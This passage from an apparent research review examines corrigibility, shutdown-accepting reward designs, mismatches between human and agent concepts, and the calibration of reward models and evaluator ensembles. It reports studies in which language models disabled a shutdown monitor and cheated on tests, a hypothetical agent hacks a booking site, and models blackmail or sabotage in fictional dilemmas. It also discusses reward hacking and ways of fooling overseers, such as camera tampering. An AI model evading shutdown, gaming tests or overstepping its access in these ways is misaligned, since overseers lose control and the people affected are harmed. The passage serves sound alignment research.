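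Carey and Everitt also suggest letting an agent pursue any task, subject to their conditions of obedience, human vigilance and harmless shutdown. But their definitions of vigilance and harm refer to the person's true utility, and designers who knew that utility could have the agent maximise it instead. Carey and Everitt suggest partial substitutes, such as AI advisers that debate a plan, tools that detect lying, and penalties for large or irreversible effects. The constraints would also permit some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, because a vigilant person would still prefer to let it continue.

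Nayebi's design gives the agent five separate utilities. Waiting for human approval has the largest weight, followed by keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and finally the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can pay for disobedience. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* also proves that small errors in the learned utilities lead to a small probability of failure. For example, weights of 20, 15, 10, 6 and 1 satisfy the conditions if the task utility stays between −1 and 1 and the worst irreversible action scores −0.5. The probability of failure in one round is then at most

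1.17 × (planning error + 4 × error in the utilities).

If both errors are 0.01, the bound is about 6%. But a sign error in the utility for waiting can change the total by as much as 40, which pushes the bound far above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The design removes the need to infer when to defer, but it still depends on the programmers giving the most important term the correct sign.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining several of these ideas. With non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of a lower-ranked good can make up for the loss of a higher-ranked one.

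### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson starts from any goal, including a wrong one, and changes the reward so that the agent gains nothing by resisting updates. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching a target, and there is a 50% chance that people will signal it to shut down on the way. It can press a button that disables the signal, but doing so reduces its reward by 1.

The transformation first lets the agent refuse shutdown without penalty, so the button is no longer worth pressing. Then, for each action, it gives the agent in advance the reward that action would have brought if the agent refused shutdown. Finally, it adds a small bonus (here 0.1) for accepting shutdown.

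| Action | Value under the original goal | Value after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight to the target, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent now goes straight to the target and accepts shutdown on the way. Because it cares only about the immediate reward, it has no reason to protect its future. Hudson proves that no other corrigible goal does better by the original goal's standards. An extended version also discourages the agent from creating disobedient helpers, but designers have to know which actions create them.

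In a simulated grid world, agents trained this way usually behaved as intended, while agents trained by standard methods or with extra rewards for accepting updates almost never did. Hudson also tested three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. Hudson told the models that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found an intention to cheat. When the instructions set passing the tests as the goal and mentioned that the models could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the instructions described the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1%. The models still cheated about 92% of the time, which is expected because the method makes an agent accept correction but doesn't improve its goal. The experiment changed only the instructions, so it doesn't show how training on the transformed reward would affect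 a language model.

The transformation would help with most of Carey's sign errors, because a robot with the wrong reward function would still accept shutdown. It would probably still fail in the case of the detour, which the robot would take for the small extra reward, avoiding the button as a side effect. Hudson acknowledges that agents may prevent shutdown unintentionally, and advises designers to ensure that disrupting the update channel always carries at least some penalty.

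### Corrigibility as the only goal

Designers could also make accepting correction the agent's whole purpose, so that a correction wouldn't conflict with any other goal. Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* (2017) describes a closely related agent, which acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. It turns off when she presses the button because she wants it to, even if it learns nothing from the press. Fully updated deference is then much less of a problem, since an agent with perfect knowledge of her preferences would know that she wants it to stop.

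Christiano expects errors to do less harm in an agent that serves a person's current preferences than in one that defers to her in order to learn her long-term values. If an agent infers those long-term values even slightly wrongly, it may become her adversary. An agent with only a rough idea of her current preferences can still predict that she doesn't want it to lie to her and that she would like it to understand her preferences better. Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction, in which small errors tend to shrink. He concedes that an agent that has learned to be corrigible may still fail in situations unlike its training.

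Writing the goal down as a formula is risky too. Suppose designers want an agent to follow a person's instructions rather than its own guesses about her wishes. They reward it for serving her instructions in imagined cases where these differ from her wishes, and subtract how well it serves her when the two agree. People mostly ask for what they want, so the two agree in most real cases. Because of the subtraction, harming her in those cases again raises the agent's score, and it scores highest by obeying in the imagined cases and doing as much harm as possible in the real ones.

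## Can corrections reveal that an agent's concepts differ from ours?

An agent that accepts every correction can still misunderstand one, because it has to represent the correction using its own concepts. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, trace many failures in robot learning to this step. A person judges a task by the aspects she attends to, but the robot interprets her input as if she attended to the aspects it represents. This mismatch can take at least three forms.

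| Mismatch | Example | How corrections look to the agent | Confidence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent lacks a concept | It has no measure of distance to people | Wasteful under every objective | β falls, unless a known feature changes in the same way |
| The agent merges two concepts | It records open and closed cups as "cup" | Contradictory if it merges situations, consistent if it merges the person's choices | β may fall or rise |
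| The agent's concept matches ours only in familiar situations | Its "person" is an upright figure | Well explained until somebody lies down | β stays high |

The confidence estimate, β, is best suited to detecting a missing concept. When an agent merges concepts, or has a concept that fits only familiar situations, β can be high even though the agent is badly wrong.

### Two actions recorded as one

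In an example from Carey, a person repeatedly chooses between a better action, a⁺, and a worse one, a⁻. The agent represents both as a single action, a, and does a⁻ whenever it decides to do a. Carey gives no payoffs, so suppose a⁺ is worth +1 each time and a⁻ is worth −1.

During the ten rounds of the obedience test, the person chooses a⁺ every time and gains 10. The agent records ten choices of a, all of which it predicted. It passes the test, starts to act on its own estimate, and does a⁻ in every round from then on. She now loses 1 each round instead of gaining 1. After 1,000 rounds she is 2,000 worse off than if she had kept choosing, and the agent's records contain no sign of a problem.

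The confidence estimate doesn't help. If a is the only action on the agent's list, the noisily rational formula gives it a probability of 1 under every objective and every β, so the ten choices contain no information. If the list also includes doing nothing, the choices make the agent more confident. Suppose the agent values a at 1 and doing nothing at 0. Ten choices of a have a probability of 99.95% at β = 10 and about 0.1% at β = 0. This favours the high β by roughly 1,000 to one, although the agent has misunderstood all ten choices.

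An observer who recorded a⁺ and a⁻ separately would see the person choose a⁺ ten times in a row. If she were indifferent between them, the probability of this would be 1 in 1,024, so the observer would have strong evidence that she prefers a⁺. Merging a⁺ and a⁻ destroys this evidence before any test can use it. The data-processing inequality, a general result in information theory, implies that merging outcomes never makes two hypotheses easier to tell apart. A test computed in the agent's own concepts can therefore detect a mismatch only if the mismatch lowers the probability of what the agent records.

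Carey points out that a⁺ could be the act of shutting down. Suppose an agent records both "shut down" and "pause for a minute" as "stop moving", and always carries out "stop moving" by pausing. It could predict perfectly when people want it to stop moving and still never shut down. Making the agent more obedient wouldn't solve this if it still had to translate every order into the same list of actions.

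The person's reaction to what the agent does can expose the merger. Suppose she objects the first time it does a⁻, and the agent interprets her objection as choosing nothing over a. That choice has a probability of about 0.005% at β = 10 and 50% at β = 0, so one objection turns odds of 1,000 to one for β = 10 into about 11 to one for β = 0. The obedience test misses this evidence because it ends before the agent acts on its own estimate. An agent that kept estimating β would notice the problem after one bad action, but it still wouldn't know what she had objected to. If that action was a failure to shut down, noticing the problem afterward could be too late.

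### Two situations recorded as one

Merged situations are easier to detect than merged actions. Suppose a person pulls the robot's arm away from a laptop only when it is carrying an open cup, but the robot doesn't record whether cups are open. If half the cups are open, she corrects it on half the trips, though the robot represents every trip as the same situation. No objective in its space predicts both her corrections and her inaction, so an estimate from all the trips gives a low β. If nine cups in ten are open, however, she corrects the robot on 90% of trips, and the exceptions look like slight carelessness.

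Ngui and colleagues tested this case with feature traces. The traces moved away from the laptop when the cup was open, and an equal number indicated no preference when it was closed. FERL has no input for the state of the cup, so it learned the same feature for open and closed cups. Two models that represent the scene as a graph had almost no error for the closed cup.

Data that the robot records but doesn't use in its objective may help it tell whether its objective merges situations that the person treats differently or the person is just careless. Suppose the open cups are full and therefore heavier, and the robot can measure the load on its joints. Suppose also that she corrects ten of 20 trips, and these are exactly the ten with a heavy cup. If she had chosen ten trips at random, the chance of this would be 1 in 184,756. The robot could then infer that weight, or something correlated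 with it, matters to her. It couldn't do this if none of its sensors distinguished the two kinds of cup.

The person, rather than the agent, may merge two concepts. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes Alice, who wants coffee from a bakery inside a closed courtyard. She could reach it through an unlocked building, but she assumes all the buildings are locked and goes to a fast-food restaurant instead. An observer who assumes she knows about the unlocked building concludes that she prefers fast food. If she walks straight to the restaurant, β is high even though the inferred preference is wrong.

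Rane and colleagues simulated walkers on grids whose blocks have notches they can pass through. Some walkers didn't notice the notches and reached their preferred goal in only one of three demonstrations. A learner that inferred only rewards inferred with high confidence that these walkers preferred the other goal. A second learner, which also inferred whether the walkers understood the notches, got the preference right. When 100 people watched the same paths, their judgements were much closer to the second learner's.

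The possible loss from ignoring the person's concepts grows quickly with the time horizon. Rane and colleagues bound it by the product of the largest reward, the difference between how the world works and how the person thinks it works, and γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. The last term is 90 at γ = 0.9 and 9,900 at γ = 0.99.

The more successful learner had an advantage because "doesn't notice notches" was one of its two candidate ways of seeing the grid. A learner without the right candidate would have the same problem as a robot whose objective space lacks the right objective.

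### Concepts that match only in familiar situations

Suppose a robot keeps hot coffee away from people, but its concept of a person is an upright figure. As long as everyone is standing or sitting up, "person" and "upright figure" explain every correction equally well, so more corrections don't change the odds between them, and β is high under both. The first evidence of a difference comes when somebody lies down, and by then the robot may already be carrying coffee over them.

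Christiano and colleagues analyse a harder version, in which an AI system guards a diamond. People train a component called the reporter to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the room, using scenes they can judge for themselves. Two kinds of reporter would give the same answers in training: a "direct translator", which reads the answer from the AI's own model of the room, and a "human simulator", which works out what a person would believe after watching the camera's video. Their answers differ only when the AI finds a plan that would fool the person, for example by tampering with the camera.

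Human mistakes can make the wrong reporter look better. If people label one scene in 100 incorrectly, the human simulator reproduces their errors and the direct translator doesn't. The human simulator then fits the training data better, and would also get a higher confidence estimate based on the same labels.

Varied situations can supply evidence that familiar ones lack. Suppose that "person" and "upright figure" lead to different corrections in 1% of ordinary situations. A random sample of 100 situations has a 37% chance of including none of these, and a sample of about 300 has a 5% chance. If an experimenter chooses scenes so that half of them separate the two concepts, five scenes are enough to bring that chance below 5%. Ngui and colleagues got this kind of evidence when they moved a laptop away from the cup beside it.

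*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) applies the same principle to concept directions in language models, which are directions in a model's activation space that should track a concept. In the training data, the environment strongly predicts the correct label, so a direction can score well by tracking only the environment. The test weakens, removes or reverses this correlation, which should make a direction perform worse if it tracks the environment but not if it tracks the concept.

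Somebody still has to think of what to vary. Christiano and colleagues work through several attempts to get around this:

- A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels what really happened. This rules out a reporter that copies an ordinary observer. It doesn't rule out one that copies an ideal human observer, who would still miss tampering based on physics that no human understands.
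- AI assistants teach people more about the world so that they can label harder scenes. But it may take far more computation to train an AI that can explain what it knows than to train one that only makes good predictions.
- People adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. In the worst case, this model contains nothing that corresponds to a diamond, and it is unclear how people could use it to label anything except the video itself.

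The essay *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a more basic puzzle about this programme. Extending our concepts safely to new situations may require an understanding of our values. If a finite, narrow set of answers to factual questions were enough to do this, it is unclear where the information about values would come from, because the answers were deliberately limited to facts.

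### When the agent replaces its concepts

An agent's concepts can also stop matching ours because it has learned something. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) uses "ontological crisis" for the problem that an agent may no longer be able to define its goal after it changes its model of the world. For example, an agent might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model without clearly defined atoms, it no longer knows how to evaluate a state of the room. Earlier corrections may not resolve this, because the agent recorded them in its old concepts.

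De Blanc proposes translating the goal with a map from the states of the new model to those of the old one. The agent chooses this map and one in the opposite direction so that each model predicts the other's behaviour and observations as well as possible. A new state then gets the average value of the old states it maps to, weighted by their probabilities.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a four-cell corridor, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best map that de Blanc's program found sends each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one. It sends the new second and fourth cells to the old second and third, and the new middle cell to each of those two with a probability of about one half. The right end keeps its value of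 1 and all the other cells get 0, as one would expect.

If the agent's goal had been to stand in the third of four cells, the same map would give the fourth of the five new cells a value of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5, which may not be what the programmer wanted. The divided mapping shows where the goal has become ambiguous before anyone has corrected the agent, and a single correction in the middle of the corridor could then resolve the ambiguity. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it is computationally intractable for large models.

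Alignment researchers call it "model splintering" when concepts that worked in one model of the world fail in another. Concept extrapolation is the attempt to extend such concepts safely. An agent could keep several versions of its goal that matched in past situations and become cautious when they diverge. For example, the robot with the coffee could treat "upright figure", "warm body" and "something that talks" as three possible definitions of "person". If somebody falls asleep on the floor, only "warm body" still applies, so the robot can stop and ask before it moves.

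This warning comes earlier than a low β, which appears only after somebody has corrected the robot. However, it works only if at least one candidate doesn't share the mistake. It also wouldn't detect Carey's merger, because every version of the goal would be based on the same record of a.

### Comparing representations directly

In their 2023 review, Bobu and colleagues propose a measure of how well a robot's representation matches a person's. They write φ_R for the robot's representation of a situation and φ_H for the person's, and define their alignment as

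−min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ × (number of dimensions of φ_R).

The sum runs over situations. F is a linear map that recovers the person's representation from the robot's as closely as possible, and λ sets the penalty for extra dimensions, which might pick up irrelevant correlations. Bobu and colleagues restrict F to linear maps because a more complex map could need many human labels.

This measure detects Carey's merger. Suppose the person represents a⁺ as +1 and a⁻ as −1, while the agent represents both as 1. The best F predicts 0 for both actions, which leaves a squared error of 1 for each. The error would be no larger if the agent had no representation of the actions. For "upright figure", the result depends on which situations the sum includes. If everybody in them is upright, the error is zero.

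The measure requires information about φ_H that a correction doesn't provide. Bobu and colleagues therefore recommend asking people about the representation itself, for example with feature traces, before teaching the robot a task. They reviewed more than 100 papers on robot learning but found few that measured alignment. One of these compared FERL with learning from raw observations.

Good predictions don't guarantee that any such map exists. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that agree on every prediction about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables. They prove that one agent can be sure its variable is a function of the other's, whatever variable the other uses, only if its own variable meets two conditions:

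- Each part of the observations is enough by itself to determine the variable.
- Given the variable, the parts contain no further information about each other.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions for chunks of the gas that are far enough apart. Every chunk has the same temperature, and the chunks' microscopic states are independent given that temperature. The theorem also holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

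This gives people some reason to expect that an agent whose predictions match theirs represents temperature in some form. They have no such guarantee for "the cup my grandmother gave me", because most parts of the scene contain no information about who gave the cup to whom. The theorem also doesn't cover Carey's agent if the person's predictions distinguish a⁺ from a⁻ and the agent's don't. Where the theorem applies, it shows that a translation exists but not how to find it.

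Christiano and colleagues call the search for this translation "ontology identification" when the AI's model is a simple probabilistic one that corresponds in some way to a human's. In the classic example, the human thinks in terms of solid objects and the AI thinks in terms of atoms. Christiano and colleagues worry much more about messy mismatches, in which parts of the AI's reasoning don't correspond to anything a person would recognise as an abstraction.

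### Measuring concepts inside a model

Christiano and colleagues conclude that behavioural evidence probably isn't enough, because many reporters behave alike in training and some fail later. Researchers have begun to compare human concepts with the internal representations of language and vision models.

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared human categories with the groups that form when items are sorted by how similar their representations are inside a language model. It tested more than 40 models, using classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, agreement averaged about 0.45 for the models' input embeddings and peaked at about 0.55 in later layers. The models did much worse on typicality, such as how good an example of furniture a chair is, and for most of them the correlation with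 human ratings was below 0.2.

The models therefore reproduce the rough boundaries of human categories much better than the internal structure of those categories. This matters in unfamiliar situations because two concepts that match on typical cases may differ on unusual ones. Shani and colleagues tested only open models because they needed access to the embeddings.

Training can bring a model's representations closer to human judgements. In *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026), the final-layer representations of language models trained on concepts matched human judgements of sentence similarity better than those of comparison models did. Giving the concepts more weight in training improved the match further.

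Other researchers rely on the models' answers. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked 77 open models which of two items was more similar to a third. They collected 35,000 answers from each model, covering 128 concepts such as "lion" and "banjo". Answers from models with instruction tuning, which trains them to follow requests, matched people's significantly better. Studdiford and colleagues used answers rather than activations partly because there is no general way to identify which parts of different models contain the relevant knowledge.

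An overall score of this kind could easily miss a merger of two concepts. The 128 concepts form 8,128 pairs, so merging one pair would barely change the average, even if the difference between those two concepts was the one that mattered.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) checks concepts individually. Its models learn a vector for each concept that makes certain words more likely. Another language model rates how well these words fit the concept's human label, from 1 for no relationship to 5 for an unambiguous match. Training doesn't directly reward a good match, so a low rating can show that the label is misleading. A high rating is less informative, because a concept that responds only to upright figures could still favour words such as "man" and "woman" and get a 5.

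Two studies of vision models come closer to testing concepts in unfamiliar situations. One of them, *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026), compares a model's activations on new images with its usual activations for the same class. Activations for Turkish roads differed clearly from those for Indian roads, but activations for sleeping cats did not differ clearly from those for standing cats. This check could warn a designer before deployment, but it measures how unusual the activations are, not whether the concept is wrong. A model might fail to recognise a person lying down even if her image produced no unusual activations.

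*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also checks what a model's activations represent. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once, and researchers can label these components as concepts. A language model judged whether the active concepts matched the image for 200 familiar and 400 unfamiliar images. The concepts matched the unfamiliar images less often, and the gap was larger in the later layers. This is direct evidence that concepts which fit familiar inputs can fit new ones less well, and the method can detect this without human corrections.

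Someone inspecting the agent's internals could easily find Carey's merger, because a⁺ and a⁻ would produce the same record. But they would first have to suspect that the agent confuses these two actions, and then compare their records.

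## Could the method work in large language models?

Bobu and colleagues' robot had a short list of features, a physical measure of effort, and recordings of pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. A large language model has none of these. Developers commonly train such models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to score the preferred answers higher, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. Nobody chooses the features inside the reward model, and a rater clicks on an answer with the same effort whatever her reason. Developers also have no standard set of corrections labelled according to whether the reward model can represent the reason behind them.

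A language model has an advantage over the robot arm because it usually has concepts of the things people care about. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, recalls worrying that a robot told to clean a room would clear away a house of cards. Google's model Gemini can now infer that the owner probably wants to keep it. Her concern now is that developers have no reliable way to make this knowledge part of the training target. Asking the model doesn't reliably solve this either. In one of her examples, a model rejected a plan to make people merely think they were happy when it had to explain its answer, but accepted the plan when it could only say yes or no. A feature can therefore be missing from the reward even though the language model has the concept.

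### A β for every topic

The noisily rational formula carries over to reward models. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers, a rater prefers a with probability

σ(β(r(a) − r(b))), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

Standard training fixes β at 1. After training, an auditor could freeze the scores, collect new comparisons, and fit β separately for each topic, such as medical advice or poetry.

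| How often raters choose the higher-scoring answer | β |
|---|---|
| 88% | 1.0 |
| 60% | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 30% | −0.4 |

With 100 comparisons on each topic, the standard errors are between 0.10 and 0.15, so the auditor could easily tell a β of 1.0 from a β of 0.2. A negative β means raters tend to want the opposite of what the reward model rewards. Bobu and colleagues rule out negative values for the robot, but they would be a useful warning in auditing a reward model.

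One comparison provides less evidence than one push can. A rater chooses the lower-scoring answer with a probability of 12% at β = 1 and 50% at β = 0, so one such choice favours β = 0 by only about four to one. The robot can learn more from a push because it can calculate how much gentler the push could have been.

The scores can also hide a low β. If a reward model trains on comparisons in which raters agree only 60% of the time, it learns to score the two answers about 0.4 points apart instead of 2. That gap predicts 60% agreement at β = 1, so β doesn't look low. A low β will mostly appear on topics or kinds of answers that the training comparisons didn't cover well.

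This β also tests only one objective, whereas the robot raises a flag only if β is low for every set of weights it could have. To approximate the robot's test, an auditor could keep the reward model's internal features, refit only the last layer's weights to some of the new comparisons, and compute β on the rest. If β rises, the features were adequate and only their weights were wrong. If it stays low, either a feature is missing or the raters are unreliable. The auditor has to hold some comparisons back because a last layer with 4,096 weights can fit almost any 1,000 comparisons perfectly, as rich objective spaces tend to do.

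Corrections that users make in ordinary conversation are harder to use. An edit can count as a comparison in which the new text beats the old. But the language model was trained to write text that scores well, so most edits will lower the score, even when they concern something the reward model measures. The robot has the same problem, since its planned path is already the best one under its current objective. There, the method checks whether the push was an efficient way to change the features. Text has no obvious equivalent, and the length of an edit is a poor measure of effort, because inserting "not" can reverse an answer while a complete rewrite may change only its tone.

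### Raters who disagree for a reason

Suppose half the raters always prefer short answers and the other half always prefer long ones. They choose the higher-scoring answer 50% of the time, so β is zero even though no rater is noisy. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the cause hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the reward model. It could be the rater's identity, her instructions, or a fact available to her but not to the model.

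Hidden context can also do harm without lowering β. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises high school students on college admissions, and most of the users who give feedback come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grant and 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning it is worth 3.2 units on average, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out. The reward model learns to score the omission about 1.4 points higher, which predicts the 80% exactly at β = 1.

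Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that raters prefer an answer to the alternatives. A rater who cares a lot about a comparison has no more influence on it than one who hardly cares. They also prove that no method can always correctly rank answers by their average value to raters from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

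Their own method, distributional preference learning, doesn't remove this limit but can show where hidden context matters. It gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. In the simpler version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the probability that a rater prefers a to b is

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread has the same effect as a low β, but the model learns it separately for each answer. To summarise a whole data set, Siththaranjan and colleagues use r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers' means. The rest comes from the spread within answers, which they attribute to hidden context.

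One test of the method used a public data set in which some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The data given to the model didn't show which question a rater had answered. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons and 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected the mixture. A second version, which divides the scores into categories, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 respectively. Because 0.53 came from mixed data in the first version and from harmlessness comparisons alone in the second, any threshold would need calibrating for each kind of model.

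The spread was also useful for choosing answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues gave the reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time. The category version did worse, at 32.1%, but scoring each answer near the bottom of its range reduced the rate to 13.4%. The category version's accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. The result supports acting cautiously on disagreement, but it doesn't show that the method could detect a value that no rater had expressed, because both values were present in the data.

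Later work has tried to interpret the disagreement. The agreement rate for one pair depends only on the ratio of the gap to the spread, so a small gap with a small spread can produce the same rate as a large gap with a large spread. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds coarse labels, such as good, normal and bad, to help estimate the gap and the spread separately. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) looks for a small set of consistent reward functions that together explain conflicting judgements, without needing to know who the raters were. In the example with short and long answers, two opposite reward functions would explain all the judgements.

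Those two functions would fit just as well if every rater had chosen at random. Saravanan, Salla and Kota prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) that anonymous choices between two answers reveal only the average preference. An even split may come from random choices, from two groups with stable, opposing preferences, or from people who have no preference but must choose. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some ratings reflect no underlying preference.

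Saravanan and colleagues show that researchers can separate these cases by changing the survey to ask the same rater twice and to let raters abstain. The chance that two different raters disagree, minus the chance that one rater disagrees with herself, is exactly half the variance that comes from stable differences between people. So far they have tested this only on synthetic data.

Their analysis doesn't cover the case where the reward model is missing a feature, but it extends to that case easily. If all raters care whether a quotation is genuine, and the reward model can't distinguish genuine quotations from fake ones, its scores predict the raters' choices no better than chance, even though the raters agree with each other. The table gives idealised figures for four topics on which β is zero.

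| Why β is zero | Two raters make the same choice | One rater repeats her choice | Raters abstain if they can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters choose at random | 50% | 50% | Rarely |
| Two equal groups want opposite things | 50% | 100% | Rarely |
| Raters have no preference | 50% | 50% | Usually |
| All raters care about something the reward model lacks | 100% | 100% | Rarely |

Showing the same pair to two people therefore provides evidence missing from β, as would several pushes whose wasted parts all pointed the same way. It also takes little work compared with labelling corrections by their cause.

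### Errors that every judge shares

Human ratings are expensive, so researchers often train several reward models and treat disagreement among them as a sign of doubt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *Helping or Herding?*. For each task and model size, they made 25 reward models from five language models trained from scratch with different random seeds. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data but disagreed more about the outputs of a model trained against one of them. Combining five reward models, each made from a different language model, helped. On a summarisation task, the summaries that the combined score selected beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model.

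The ensemble failed where its members made the same mistake. In the human comparisons for a chatbot, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, the chatbot wrote lists about half the time. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training can push a model's outputs far from the original data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

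Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that this problem is general. They treat a judge's score as the answer's true quality plus the judge's error. If three judges all give an answer 8 points, it may deserve 8, or it may deserve 3 with every judge 5 points too generous. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation based on them alone can reveal the shared error. Detecting it takes an outside measure of quality or further assumptions.

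Low disagreement can even accompany higher risk. The following figures come from applying their formulas to four judges, each with an error variance of 1.

| Correlation between the judges' errors | Average disagreement | Variance of the error in their average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.075 | 0.925 |

Real judges' errors are quite strongly correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to classify how pairs of sentences relate, using 1,000 items with 100 human labels each. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would have produced fewer than one such case. About 9% of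 the models' 319 unanimous answers were wrong, and a warning based on disagreement would have missed those errors. The panel included models that newer ones have since overtaken, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Training a model against an ensemble of evaluators makes their shared errors matter more. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that as an ensemble grows, a model trained on it approaches the one that best fits the ensemble's average, including any bias the members share. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), an ensemble scored a model's solutions to school mathematics problems. Late in training, the reward kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. Ensembles still have some value. When Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among candidate solutions to similar problems, the choice was correct 2.8 percentage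 points more often than with single models.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports a more optimistic result. Its method divides an action's estimated value by one plus two measures of doubt: the spread among the agent's own five value estimates and the spread among human ratings. In a grid world with three traps that gave a misleading reward, it reduced visits to the traps by 93.6%. But the experiments used grid worlds and simulated walking robots, not language models. The human ratings were also synthetic, and one of the three simulated raters had noise five times as large at the traps as elsewhere, so the data indicated where the traps were.

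In a smaller test without the simulated raters, using the spread among the agent's own estimates still cut trap visits from about 16 to 4, which is better evidence. But the agent in the larger grid earned an average reward of only 1.2, when reaching the goal was worth 10, so it may have avoided the traps partly by doing very little.

A topic-by-topic β has an advantage over all these ensemble methods because it compares the scores with new human choices. Suppose a reward model gives lists 2 extra points, but raters choose the list only half the time. β for lists is then zero, no matter how many other reward models also give lists extra points. The new comparisons would have to include answers from the trained chatbot, since lists were rare in the original data.

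The method can't detect mistakes that the raters share with the reward model. Dragan gives the example of a user who asks an AI system to book a table at a full restaurant. The system hacks the booking site and replaces somebody else's name with hers. She sees the reservation and gives a thumbs up. The reward model predicts her approval correctly, so β is high, although she would object if she knew what had happened.

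### How current models take correction

Developers correct language models mostly by training them further, and the results depend heavily on what the corrections contain. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmail or sabotage. An older Claude model misbehaved in 22% of them. Training it on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant behaved well in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it reached about 1%.

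These gains did not carry over to separate audits of the model's behaviour. A very different data set, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, did better. It matched the best result on the fictional dilemmas with 3 million tokens (word fragments) instead of 85 million, and the model trained on it also did best in the audits. The quality of the answers mattered as much as the choice of topic. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

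After thousands of training examples about blackmail, the model's behaviour fits the corrections on blackmail well, so any confidence estimate computed on that topic would be high even if the model still misbehaved elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues similarly warn that training on cases like those in their tests makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. An auditor would therefore have to compute β in situations that differ from the corrections.

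Models can also learn different things from the same corrections. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about the values they should have, then gave them all the same alignment training. Models trained on different documents learned different values. The corrections were consistent with several explanations, and the earlier training determined which one the models learned, much like a prior in Bayesian inference.

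Kutasov and colleagues also saw the effect of narrow training in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on artificial dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in that test. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. If a model learns a correction too narrowly, people have to repeat it in each new setting, which is nearly the opposite of the problem caused by the robot's unintended learning.

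Kutasov et al. and Li et al. measured what models do after training, but neither tested a confidence estimate or measured whether a model could detect that a correction lay outside its objectives. No published study seems to have tested this in a language model. The closest work is Siththaranjan et al.'s use of r² to detect a mixture of two known objectives.

### An experiment that would test it

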